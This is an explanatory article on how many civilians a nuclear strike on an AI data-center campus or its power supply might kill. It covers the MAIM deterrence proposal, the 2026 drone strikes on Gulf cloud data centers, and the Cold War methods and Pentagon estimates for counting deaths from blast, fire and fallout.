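# Civilian casualties from nuclear strikes on data centers and their power supply

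## Why do civilian casualties matter in proposals to attack AI data centers?

An AI data center is a large building, or a group of them, filled with the computers that train and run artificial intelligence. Since 2023 several writers on AI policy have argued that a government might have to destroy a data center in another country. In 2025 three of them advised governments to build data centers far from cities so that an attack would spare city residents. This advice is more plausible for an attack with a conventional bomb or a drone than for a nuclear strike. A nuclear explosion kills by blast, fire and radioactive fallout, which can travel well beyond the site. The loss of a shared power or water supply can also kill people the explosion didn't reach. The value of remote siting in a nuclear war therefore depends on how many civilians would still die.

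### What a frontier data-center campus is

Most data centers look like plain warehouses from outside and contain long halls of server racks, with equipment to power and cool them. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, estimate that a traditional data center needs about 20 megawatts, as much as 15,000 to 20,000 American homes use. AI data centers need far more. They run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and a single rack of GPUs can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of conventional processors. Training a large model, the long computation that turns data into a working system, can occupy more than 100,000 GPUs. Vogt and Kollars expect that one training run could soon require up to a gigawatt, which at the same ratio is as much as 750,000 to a million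 homes use.

A site of this size is a campus of data-center buildings with its own substations and cooling plant, and often its own generators. It is a "frontier" site if the most capable models of the day are trained or run there. One facility planned in Montana would cover 13,000 acres and draw 7.2 gigawatts. A campus proposed for rural Utah would cover 40,000 acres, about 60 square miles, with a dedicated gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. Developers plan to build 67 percent of new American facilities in rural areas because energy is cheaper there, so a good deal of AI computing is already moving away from cities.

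To a military planner, AI data centers are large, fixed and expensive objects that depend on local power, water and data lines. Damaging one hurts its owner and every organization that relies on it. Frontier AI gives governments a motive to attack that ordinary data centers do not. If a government believes a rival is about to build a system far more capable than any human, it may fear that the rival will use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. The computers that could produce such a system are at a few sites, and destroying them might look like the last chance to stop it.

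### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, turned this fear into a theory of deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War principle that neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) because its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, since an AI project is relatively easy to sabotage.

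A threat of nuclear retaliation can deter an attack without ever being carried out. MAIM, by contrast, is a threat to interfere in advance, and "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will carry out at least the milder forms of it. The harm each form would do to bystanders is therefore a practical question.

The forms escalate, starting with espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far it has got. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run, followed by open cyberattacks on targets such as cooling systems or power plants. After that come "kinetic attacks on datacenters or corresponding power plants", meaning attacks with physical force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such attacks are probably unnecessary, but still include them as a step before wider war.

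*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large AI data centers in remote places, so that a strike on one need not draw a city into the conflict. It bases this on a Cold War principle it calls city avoidance, under which the superpowers put missile silos and command posts far from large population centers.

The Intercept (2026) makes the same comparison from the neighbors' standpoint. Planners called the American missile silos in the thinly populated Upper Midwest a "nuclear sponge" because they would draw Soviet warheads toward farmland and away from cities. This protected people in the cities but endangered people on the farms, and Cold War casualty studies later examined how far the harm would have spread beyond the farms. Unlike a silo, a data center has a civilian workforce and often shares a power grid and a water supply with the towns around it.

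### The strikes of March 2026

All this was theoretical until March 1, 2026, when Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates before sunrise. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against several neighboring states. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, identifies this as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure, meaning computing that a company rents to any customer. In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power, and further damage from the water used to fight the fires.

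The outage affected a much wider area than the fires. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 Amazon services were down in the region. Businesses, financial institutions and government bodies depended on them, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). People in the Emirates could not open banking and food-delivery apps, and ten days later the Emirati sites were still not working normally. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cited a report of another strike on Amazon's operations in Bahrain at the start of April.

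Some of the damage was permanent. Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate clusters of data centers designed to fail independently of one another. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates. By then, the Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

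It is unclear whether anyone was killed or hurt at these data centers, and no public casualty count seems to exist. Amazon did not say whether the March strikes had injured any employees, according to a B360 Nepal report at the time. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at an unnamed company's facility in April but gave no casualty details.

In the Gulf, a few drones with ordinary explosives put commercial data centers out of service for months and made one zone's data permanently inaccessible, so nuclear weapons seem unnecessary for such attacks. But the Gulf sites were cloud centers within easy reach of Iran. The frontier campuses of the United States and China mostly lie inside the borders of nuclear powers, which Vogt and Kollars think protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Even a conventional strike on those campuses would be an attack on a nuclear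 power's homeland.

### Where the number of dead enters the argument

The Gulf strikes also prompted legal analysis that shows one reason why the civilian toll matters. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may strike only military objectives. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the usual two-part test, which requires that the object make an effective contribution to military action and that destroying it offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data center that processes military intelligence or runs military AI would meet this test, but one that had only trained a model in the past would not. The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, about a harder case. Anthropic built its model Claude partly in an Amazon data center in Indiana, and the American military reportedly used Claude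 to speed up its airstrikes on Iran. Kalpouzos said the data center's legal status would depend on how it was being used at the time of the attack.

An attack that passes that test must also satisfy the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the attacker can expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that are excessive in relation to the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to civilian servers counts as civilian harm when the building also serves the military, but they agree that harm to the people in and around the building does. On Just Security's reading, an attacker must also weigh indirect harm where it leads to death, injury or damage. RUSI similarly argues that even if a strike hits no civilians, the outages and their effect on other critical services can still harm them. A remote site has fewer people nearby, but its remoteness does much less to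 protect people elsewhere who depend on the same power supply.

Civilian casualties also affect how the attacked government responds. A government that has lost a building and a few machines can limit its retaliation more easily than one that has lost a town. City avoidance depends on this expectation, as does the claim that the upper rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder stop short of general war.

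### Who has proposed what

The idea of striking Chinese data centers reached the Washington policy press in August 2026 through coverage of *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. *Superpowers and AGI* examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Its executive summary does not mention strikes. Its closest recommendation is to hold a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI."

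Press accounts go much further. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as saying "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, reports that he called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. The OECD's automated incident monitor, in *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), summarized this as a think tank "suggesting military strikes", which omits most of the qualifications. Planning for an option is not the same as recommending it, and the strikes in these accounts are conventional.

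Hu Xijin, a retired Chinese journalist with a large online following who is not an official, responded within days in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (胡, 2026). He argued that China should treat an American strike on its data centers as a declaration of war, hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and then fire an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead at the American mainland. He also wanted China to pass 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and called nuclear force the final card. His column shows how quickly the rhetoric can escalate. Even a conventional missile would carry a nuclear risk, because a country that sees an intercontinental missile coming cannot be sure whether its warhead is nuclear.

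Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in TIME magazine in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky has since explained that it was not, and that he meant the other side might respond to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first and sees no reason to prefer them for destroying a data center.

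None of these people has proposed a nuclear strike on a data center. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write of kinetic attacks, Stokes reportedly of conventional munitions, Yudkowsky of airstrikes, and Hu of a conventional warhead. But a conventional strike on a nuclear-armed state could escalate to nuclear war, and in a war already under way, nuclear planners might consider a campus that trains military AI as a target, alongside silos and bomber bases. The comparison with silos might also suggest that remoteness would limit the damage from a nuclear attack on data centers, as it was supposed to for missiles, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not draw that conclusion.

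### The premise

That further step rests on a testable claim that a nuclear strike on a remote site could kill so few civilians that it would count as restrained. A "restrained" strike here is one in which the attacker deliberately limits both what it hits and how many civilians die.

The premise has some basis, because some of the planned campuses are in very sparsely populated areas, where a single explosion would immediately kill far fewer people than it would over a city. But it holds only if the deaths stay near the site, and wind can carry fallout far away. Many other people must also not depend on the lost power stations and water supplies to survive. And the leaders of the country under attack must see the strike as limited while they are deciding how to respond, probably before anyone has counted the dead.

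No published study appears to estimate the casualties of a nuclear strike on a data center. Anyone estimating them has to rely on the known effects of nuclear explosions, Cold War studies of attacks on missile silos and military bases, counts of the people who live around new data center campuses, and records of what happens to populations that lose electricity and water.

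## How are deaths from a nuclear explosion estimated?

Most published estimates of deaths from a nuclear explosion use the same procedure. The analyst draws rings around the explosion, works out how strong the blast would be in each ring, counts the people who live there and multiplies by a death rate:

D = Σ (Aᵢ × ρᵢ × mᵢ)

Here D is the number of deaths, Aᵢ is the area of ring i, ρᵢ is the number of people per square mile in that ring, and mᵢ is the share of its people who die. Σ means adding up the results for all the rings. Deaths from fallout need a separate sum because fallout follows the wind.

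The areas affected by the explosion are calculated from physics, and the population densities come from a census. The death rates come largely from Hiroshima, which the United States destroyed in August 1945 with a bomb of about 15 kilotons. These rates are the weakest part of the calculation, because many later weapons are far more powerful and a larger explosion may not kill the same proportion of people in each area.

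*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) is a standard public account of the method. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, wrote it for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

### Blast

A nuclear explosion drives air outward, which produces a jump in pressure and a violent wind. Analysts measure the jump as overpressure, in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal. OTA calculates that 5 psi puts more than 180 tons of force on the wall of a typical two-story house and comes with a wind of about 160 miles per hour. The human body can withstand up to 30 psi of pressure alone. Most people killed by blast die because a building falls on them, the wind throws them against something, or debris hits them.

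OTA estimates that a one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) air burst produces an overpressure of 10 psi about 3 miles from the point below the explosion, where most factories and commercial buildings collapse. The overpressure falls to 5 psi at 4.4 miles, enough to destroy a typical house, and to 1 psi at 11.6 miles, where flying glass is the main danger.

Weapons of other yields produce the same pressures at other distances. Glasstone and Dolan's handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* gives the usual conversion:

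d = d₁ × W^(1/3)

W is the yield in kilotons, d₁ is the distance at which a one-kiloton explosion produces a given overpressure, and d is the distance at which the larger explosion produces it. The relation holds if the height of the burst grows in the same proportion as the distance. Theodore Postol (1986), then at Stanford University, explains in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* that the cube root appears because blast energy fills a volume, and the radius of a sphere grows only with the cube root of its volume.

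Area grows with the square of distance, so the area inside any given ring grows with W^(2/3). If the yield falls from one megaton to 100 kilotons, the radius of the 5-psi ring shrinks from 4.4 miles to about 2, and the area inside it shrinks from about 61 square miles to 13, which is more than a fifth of the original area.

### OTA's death rates, applied to Detroit

OTA divided the area around an explosion into four zones of overpressure and gave each zone a death rate and an injury rate. The table shows the rates for OTA's first case, a one-megaton surface burst in the middle of Detroit at night.

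| Overpressure | Distance (miles) | Area (square miles) | Residents | Dead | Injured | Death rate | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 psi | 0–1.7 | 9.1 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 0 | nearly 100% | near 0 |
| 5–12 psi | 1.7–2.7 | 13.8 | 250,000 | 130,000 | 100,000 | about 50% | about 40% |
| 2–5 psi | 2.7–4.7 | 46.5 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 180,000 | 5% | 45% |
| 1–2 psi | 4.7–7.4 | 102.6 | 600,000 | 0 | 150,000 | near 0 | 25% |

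For example, the 5–12 psi ring covers 13.8 square miles with about 18,000 residents per square mile, or roughly 250,000 people, and about half of them die. The four rings add up to about 220,000 dead and 430,000 injured, though OTA gives the total injured as 420,000. Most of the dead are within 2.7 miles of the explosion, while most of the injured are farther out, where many buildings are still standing.

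These rates depend on judgments about how people die in collapsing houses. OTA assumed that an overpressure of 5 to 6 psi would kill half the people at home, so more than half of those whose houses fell on them would survive. Lying down rather than standing doubles the overpressure at which a person in a house has an even chance of dying, from 3.5 to 7 psi.

Instead of using the table, some analysts count everyone inside the 5-psi ring as dead and everyone outside it as alive. They assume that the number of survivors inside the ring roughly equals the number of deaths outside it. In the Detroit case, this shortcut gives 320,000 deaths, compared with 220,000 using OTA's own rates, because under those rates 120,000 people inside the ring survive and only 20,000 outside it die. Both methods are reasonable, but their estimates can differ this much for the same explosion and census data, even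 before deaths from fire or fallout are included.

### The other Detroit cases, and Leningrad

OTA then varied the weapon and the city. An air burst of the same yield over the same Detroit intersection nearly doubled the estimated deaths, because an air burst spreads moderate overpressure over a wider area. OTA estimated that a 25-megaton air burst would kill 1.84 million people and injure 1.36 million. It had 25 times the yield of the smaller air burst but caused only roughly four times as many deaths. Under the two-thirds rule, the area of damage would grow about 8.5 times, but much of the added area lay outside the densest parts of the city.

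Leningrad, now St. Petersburg, had about as many people as metropolitan Detroit, 4.3 million, but they lived closer together. OTA had no detailed density data and assumed 10,000 people per square kilometer throughout the inhabited area. It used the same death rates as for Detroit, reasoning that a blast pressure of 5 psi would blow out the walls of Soviet apartment blocks and sweep out the people inside even if the steel frames stood. OTA estimated that a one-megaton air burst would cause about twice as many casualties in Leningrad as in Detroit, and that a nine-megaton burst would kill about 2.5 million people and injure 1.1 million.

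OTA also modeled ten 40-kiloton air bursts spread across Leningrad. Their combined yield was only 400 kilotons, but estimated deaths were slightly higher than for the single one-megaton weapon. This is because, under the two-thirds rule, each 40-kiloton burst covers about 0.117 times the area of a one-megaton burst, so ten cover about 1.17 times as much. Total yield is therefore a poor guide to casualties when attacks use different numbers of weapons.

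### Heat and burns

About 35 percent of the energy of a nuclear explosion leaves as a flash of heat and light, which arrives seconds before the blast. OTA found that on a clear day, a one-megaton explosion can cause third-degree burns up to about 5 miles away and blistering second-degree burns up to about 6 miles away. Third-degree burns over a quarter of the body are usually fatal without prompt specialist care. One weapon could cause more than 10,000 severe burn cases, and OTA estimated that the whole United States could treat only 1,000 or 2,000.

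The number of burn deaths depends on the weather and on how many people are outdoors or near a window facing the fireball. OTA assumed that under 1 percent of people would be exposed on a winter night and over 25 percent on a clear summer weekend afternoon. It also compared visibility of two miles with visibility of ten. Across these conditions, it estimated that burns in Detroit would add between 1,000 and 190,000 deaths for the same weapon. Adding the upper figure would nearly double the toll from blast alone.

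### The dispute over fire

An explosion over a city also starts fires. The flash ignites curtains, beds and furniture through windows, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines, stoves and electrical circuits. OTA estimated that about 10 percent of buildings would have a serious fire at 5 psi, and about 2 percent at 2 psi. The biggest disagreement about the immediate effects is whether these fires would merge into a single mass fire.

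*Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986) describes the two ways of estimating deaths. This Princeton University study was the first of its kind outside mostly classified government work. The overpressure model, the usual method in government, assumes that a person exposed to a blast pressure of 5 psi is as likely to die as someone exposed to 5 psi in Hiroshima, whatever the size of the weapon. Hiroshima's death rates include people who burned, because blast injuries and burns fell off with distance in much the same way and investigators generally could not tell which had killed a victim. The model therefore assumes that the area of fire deaths grows with yield exactly as the area of blast deaths does.

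OTA's rates give about the same death tolls as scaled data from Hiroshima. When Postol applied both methods to a hypothetical attack, the results were within a few percent of each other.

Postol objects that heat spreads differently from blast. Radiant energy spreads over the surface of an expanding sphere, and the area of that surface grows with the square of the radius. In clear air, the distance at which a given amount of heat arrives therefore grows with the square root of yield. A one-megaton explosion has about 67 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so blast distances would be about four times as large, while heat distances could be about eight times as large. Hiroshima's fire had a radius of about 2 kilometers, so the fire from a one-megaton explosion would have a radius of about 8 kilometers if it scaled with blast and about 16 if it scaled with heat. Haze and cloud would reduce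 the larger figure.

The size of the fire also affects who can escape. Hiroshima's mass fire developed about 20 minutes after the explosion, and many people were close enough to its edge to get out. In Postol's baseline case, a one-megaton explosion starts a fire 12 kilometers in radius, covering about 175 square miles, some 40 times the area that burned in Hiroshima. Hot air rising from the fire would draw in strong winds at ground level and fan the separate fires into one, and rubble would block the streets. He cites calculations in which the average air temperature in the burning zone exceeds the boiling point of water even in a lightly built city. Carbon monoxide and heat would reach people in basements, as they did in Hamburg in 1943.

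Daugherty and colleagues turned this argument into a conflagration model with three zones:

- More than 2 kilometers inside the edge of the fire, everyone dies.
- In the outer 2 kilometers of the fire, half the people die and a third suffer severe injuries, about the average within the burned area at Hiroshima.
- Beyond the fire, casualties follow the rates seen outside the burned area at Hiroshima.

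A person walking briskly along clear streets could cover about two kilometers in 20 minutes. The conflagration model was run with fire radii from 8 to 15 kilometers because no one knows how far the fire would reach. For one-megaton air bursts, it gave 1.5 to 4 times as many deaths as the older overpressure model. It also gave fewer injuries, since fire kills many of the people counted as injured in the overpressure model.

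A rough calculation that assumes an evenly spread population gives a similar answer. A fire with a radius of 12 kilometers would kill as many people as live on about 383 square kilometers. The 5-psi shortcut gives the number living on about 154 square kilometers, so the fire estimate is about 2.5 times as high.

The main argument against a mass fire is that there may be too little fuel. OTA reported a view that a firestorm needs at least 8 pounds of burnable material per square foot of ground. Hamburg had 32, a neighborhood of two-story brick rowhouses has about 5, and a typical American suburb has about 2. The blast might also blow out some fires or bury their fuel under rubble, though tests of whether blast extinguishes fires gave contradictory results. For Detroit, OTA thought a firestorm unlikely but expected fires to spread for at least a day in the 2–5 psi ring and destroy about half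 the buildings there. OTA found no basis for estimating the probability of a mass fire.

Postol replies that a fire covering hundreds of square kilometers, and lit almost at once, might not need as much fuel per square foot as a smaller one. He bases this on computer models, and no one has observed a fire of that size in a city. His historical evidence is suggestive but limited. The incendiary raid on Tokyo in March 1945 burned nearly 16 square miles and killed about 84,000 people. In Hiroshima, about 4.4 square miles burned and 70,000 to 80,000 people died. Postol attributes the difference partly to the speed of the fire and the blocked streets in Hiroshima, but blast and radiation also killed people there, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of being trapped. Records of how many people survived inside Hamburg's fire zone would help test the assumption that nearly everyone in such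 a zone dies, but Postol looked for them and found no clear figures.

The dispute is still open. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists the way blast damage and fire interact in collapsed districts among the main uncertainties, along with weather and the shadows that large buildings cast. It cites a detailed 1991 inventory that puts the fuel in American cities at 14 to 21 kilograms per square meter, below OTA's firestorm threshold of about 39. Industrial land exceeds the threshold, at 44, but commercial land, at 24, and residential land, at 13, do not. A firestorm across a whole American city is therefore unlikely if OTA's threshold is right, but if Postol is right about scale, the threshold does not apply to a fire this large.

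*Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates*, a blog post, quotes an account of research by the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden, who found that American war planners left fire out of their damage estimates. They may have done so because, as OTA explains, a planner who must be sure of destroying a target counts only the damage he can predict, and fire depends on weather and construction. That is sensible for a planner, but it makes the figures too low as estimates of deaths.

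For a dense city, the overpressure model is therefore best treated as a low estimate, and the conflagration model as a higher one that is plausible but unproven. The two estimates should be closer where buildings are few and far apart, because a mass fire needs a roughly continuous supply of fuel.

### Prompt radiation

The explosion also immediately releases a burst of nuclear radiation. Its effect depends on the dose, which OTA measures in rem, a unit of radiation damage to the body (100 rem equal one sievert, the modern unit). A dose of 300 rem received within a few days kills about 10 percent of people, 450 rem kills about half, and 600 rem kills about 90 percent. Doses between 50 and 200 rem cause nausea and lower resistance to disease.

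For a large weapon, this radiation adds few deaths. In OTA's one-megaton surface burst, a dose of 600 rem reaches 1.7 miles, where the blast kills nearly everyone. Radiation matters more for small weapons, because the range of the blast shrinks faster than the range of the radiation as yield falls. At one kiloton on open ground, a blast pressure of 5 psi reaches only 1,450 feet, while a dose of 600 rem reaches 2,650 feet. In a built-up street, walls absorb much of the radiation, and OTA expected the 600-rem dose to reach no more than about 800 feet.

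### Why a surface burst makes heavy fallout

Splitting atoms in the bomb leaves radioactive material in the fireball. If the fireball touches the ground, it vaporizes soil and draws it up into the cloud. OTA's one-megaton surface burst digs a crater about 1,000 feet across and 200 feet deep. As the cloud cools, the vaporized soil and bomb material condense together into particles. A large share of these fall within 24 hours in a long plume downwind.

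An explosion high enough to keep its fireball off the ground does not lift large amounts of soil. Its radioactive material forms very fine particles that stay in the air for months or years and lose most of their radioactivity before they land. Fallout from air bursts causes some additional cancers over the long term, but the immediate danger from fallout comes from explosions at or near the surface.

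The path of the fallout plume depends on the wind. OTA mapped fallout from its Detroit surface burst using a steady 15-mile-per-hour wind from two directions. A southwest wind carries the fallout over thinly populated Canadian farmland, while a northwest wind carries it over Cleveland, Youngstown and Pittsburgh. People in the innermost part of the plume receive a fatal dose within a week if they neither leave nor shelter. Real plumes are more irregular than the mapped ellipses because winds change with height and rain washes particles out in concentrated hot spots. OTA's estimate of 220,000 deaths from the Detroit burst excludes deaths from fallout.

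Fallout is most dangerous at first. Its dose rate falls roughly as

R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

where t is the time since the explosion in hours, R(t) is the dose rate at that time, and R₁ is the rate one hour after the explosion. The rate drops to about a tenth after 7 hours, a hundredth after 49 hours (about two days) and a thousandth after two weeks, which matches OTA's figures. Adding up the dose between times a and b gives 5 × R₁ × (a^(−0.2) − b^(−0.2)). For a person in fallout from the first hour onward, about 84 percent of the first week's dose arrives in the first two days, so shelter in those two days matters far more than shelter later.

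### Shelter

A building's protection factor is the outdoor radiation dose divided by the dose inside. Daugherty and colleagues cite averages of about 2.5 for a wooden house, 5 for a brick one, and 10 to 20 for a basement. OTA estimates that piling 18 inches of earth against the windows and exposed walls of a basement with a factor of 10 can cut the dose by another factor of 10. But few homes in the American South and West have basements.

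OTA gives an example of a shelter that cuts the radiation dose rate by a factor of 20, which is typical of a basement with earth over the windows and against the walls. If the outdoor rate is 60 rem per hour, a person who stays outside for 10 hours receives about 600 rem and almost certainly dies. In the basement the rate is 3 rem per hour, so a person receives 30 rem in 10 hours and has a good chance of surviving. If the outdoor rate is 600 rem per hour, the basement rate is 30 rem per hour, and a person there receives 300 rem in 10 hours and more after that. OTA concludes that the shelter is not good enough at this higher rate.

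The arithmetic assumes a constant dose rate, but real fallout decays, so the dose depends on when someone measures the outdoor rate. If that rate is 600 rem per hour one hour after the explosion, OTA's conclusion does not hold, because the basement dose over the rest of the first week is just under 100 rem, which a healthy adult would probably survive. The conclusion does hold if the rate is still 600 five hours after the explosion, when much of the fast decay is over. The basement dose over the rest of the week is then about 380 rem, which is between the doses that kill a tenth and a half of the people exposed.

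Shelters also protect people less in practice than in theory, because many would go out for water, food, toilets and news of their families. Daugherty and colleagues calculated that a person who spends two days behind a perfect shield and then goes outside for two hours a day has an effective protection factor of about 20. They therefore assumed that half the population would have a factor of 3 and the other half 10.

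To estimate fallout deaths, the analyst divides the map into a grid and calculates the outdoor dose in each square. Dividing that dose by the protection factors gives the doses people receive, and a curve relating dose to death gives the share who die. For example, assume that 350 rad kills half the people exposed (for fallout, a rad is about the same as a rem), and that half the population has a protection factor of 3 and the other half a factor of 10. Where the outdoor dose is 1,050 rad, people with a factor of 3 receive 350 rad and half of them die, while people with a factor of 10 receive 105 rad and nearly all live, so about a quarter of the population dies. Where the outdoor dose is 3,500 rad, nearly everyone with a factor of 3 dies and so do half of those with a factor of 10, which is about three-quarters of the population.

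The radiation dose that kills half the people exposed is uncertain. Official American estimates long put it at 450 rad for people without intensive medical treatment. A 1958 study estimated 350, based on Marshall Islanders exposed to fallout from an American test and on experiments with dogs. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later estimated 220 for Hiroshima, where many victims also had wounds and burns. Daugherty and colleagues ran their calculations at 250, 350 and 450. Survivors of a nuclear attack would probably be hungry, cold or hurt, which is a reason to use the lower values.

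### Where the people are

Census data record where people sleep, so most of these estimates describe an attack at night. OTA put downtown Detroit's resident population at about 15,000 and its working-day population at over 200,000. A daytime surface burst there would cause about 130,000 more deaths than the 220,000 estimated for a nighttime attack, and about 45,000 more injuries. The error can be large at any workplace with few residents nearby, including a data-center campus.

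The estimate also depends on how detailed the population map is. Some fallout models use squares about 4,000 yards wide, while others use regional or national averages. OTA notes that calculations give fewer deaths when they spread the population evenly than when they account for towns and cities. In thinly settled country, an average over a large area can miss the one town in the plume's path.

### What the estimates leave out

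Most of these totals include only people who die quickly, usually within 30 days, and they rarely account for combined injuries. For each distance, analysts usually pick the effect most likely to kill and ignore the others, because there is no accepted way to combine them. Animal experiments show that an otherwise survivable burn may become fatal after a radiation dose of 100 rem, which would seldom kill on its own.

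The injured may die for lack of treatment. The Detroit area in OTA's case had 63 hospitals with about 18,000 beds. More than half of those beds were inside the 5-psi ring, and only about 5,000 were outside the zone of significant damage. This would leave about one bed for every hundred injured people, and debris would keep many of them from reaching a hospital. The split between "injured" and "dead" in these tables is therefore based on more medical care than the city would have. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* reports that about 120,000 people died outright in Hiroshima and Nagasaki together, and that the toll had reached about 210,000 by 1981.

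Radiation can also cause fatal cancers years later. OTA estimated that a dose of 50 rem, too low to make most people noticeably ill, would eventually give fatal cancer to between 0.4 and 2.5 percent of those exposed. If a million people downwind received that dose, 4,000 to 25,000 of them would die this way, and a 30-day count would omit these deaths. Daugherty and colleagues included cancers in their fallout totals, which is one reason their figures are higher than the government's. The National Academies left fallout out of their 2025 assessment, so it does not update these numbers.

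Deaths from the loss of services are harder to estimate. OTA found that government estimates could not account for survivors' longer-term prospects, which depend on food, medical supplies and how well people adapt. In Detroit, OTA expected the water mains to stay mostly intact but lose pressure immediately, because the pumps would have no electricity and pipes would break where buildings fell. It assumed that the rest of the country was undamaged, so crews from nearby states could help restore the main grid within a day. After a wider attack, those crews might be sheltering from fallout, which would delay the return of power to hospitals and water pumps.

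## What did earlier studies of limited nuclear attacks find?

The claim that a nuclear attack could spare most civilians long predates AI. Between 1974 and 1988, American officials and their critics repeatedly estimated the casualties from attacks on restricted sets of targets. Most of these were counterforce attacks, which target the other side's nuclear forces, such as missile silos and bomber bases. In sixteen months, the official estimates rose from tens of thousands of casualties to millions of deaths, largely because outside experts made the Pentagon test its assumptions.

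### The Pentagon's estimates of 1974 and 1975

In March 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Congress that the United States needed ways to use nuclear weapons short of a massive attack. In his annual report, excerpted in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006), he called for options "other than suicide or surrender". He argued that the Soviet Union would find a threat against selected military targets easier to believe than one against its cities, and that a war fought this way would be less likely to grow into a full exchange. Both arguments are much weaker if a strike on military targets kills millions of people.

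Schlesinger's report described attacks that would cause "relatively few civilian casualties", and at a Senate hearing he gave figures of 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000. Daugherty and colleagues note that he never explained where these numbers came from. In *Limited Nuclear War* (Scientific American, 1976), the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel report that he also spoke that month of "hundreds of thousands" of casualties. Several senators doubted that a strike of any military value could do so little harm, and Clifford Case of New Jersey asked for the calculations.

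Schlesinger returned for a hearing on September 11, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on counterforce attacks* (1974). He now estimated that an attack on the missile silos would kill about a million people and an attack on the bomber bases about 500,000, compared with 95 to 100 million in an all-out attack. One Pentagon calculation for the silos gave 800,000 deaths, assuming a single one-megaton warhead for each of 1,054 silos and a population that had and used extensive civil defense. Schlesinger concluded that the prospect of mass civilian deaths was no reason to rule out limited attacks.

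The committee asked OTA, the congressional research office, to check the figures. OTA set up a panel under Jerome Wiesner, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with Drell as a member. In its February 1975 report, the panel objected that the Pentagon had modeled an attack no serious Soviet planner would choose, because it was not designed to destroy as many missiles and bombers as possible. The panel also questioned the assumption that city residents knew where their shelters were and would find 30 days of supplies there. It asked the Pentagon to repeat the calculations with surface bursts at the silos, several explosions around each bomber base to destroy aircraft that had just taken off, and more realistic shelter. It also asked how many weapons each attack would destroy, since a low death toll means little if nobody would have a reason to launch the attack.

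The Pentagon replied in July 1975. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976) lists the new estimates and their assumptions.

| Targets | Main assumptions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Silos only | Two 550-kiloton air bursts per silo | under 4 million |
| Silos only | One 550-kiloton air burst and one surface burst per silo | 5.6 million |
| Silos only | One 3-megaton air burst and one surface burst per silo | 18.3 million |
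| Silos only | Two 3-megaton surface bursts per silo | about 20 million |
| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | One air burst and one surface burst per silo; good shelter | 3.2 million |
| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | Two air bursts per silo; poor shelter | 6.7 million |
| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | Two surface bursts per silo; very poor shelter | 16.3 million |

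The estimate rose sevenfold, from 800,000 to 5.6 million, although the explosive power aimed at each silo rose only from 1 megaton to 1.1. The main differences are that, in the later estimate, half of the explosions were at the surface and people had less protection from fallout. Shelter makes so much difference that the lowest estimate in the table is for an attack on all three kinds of target.

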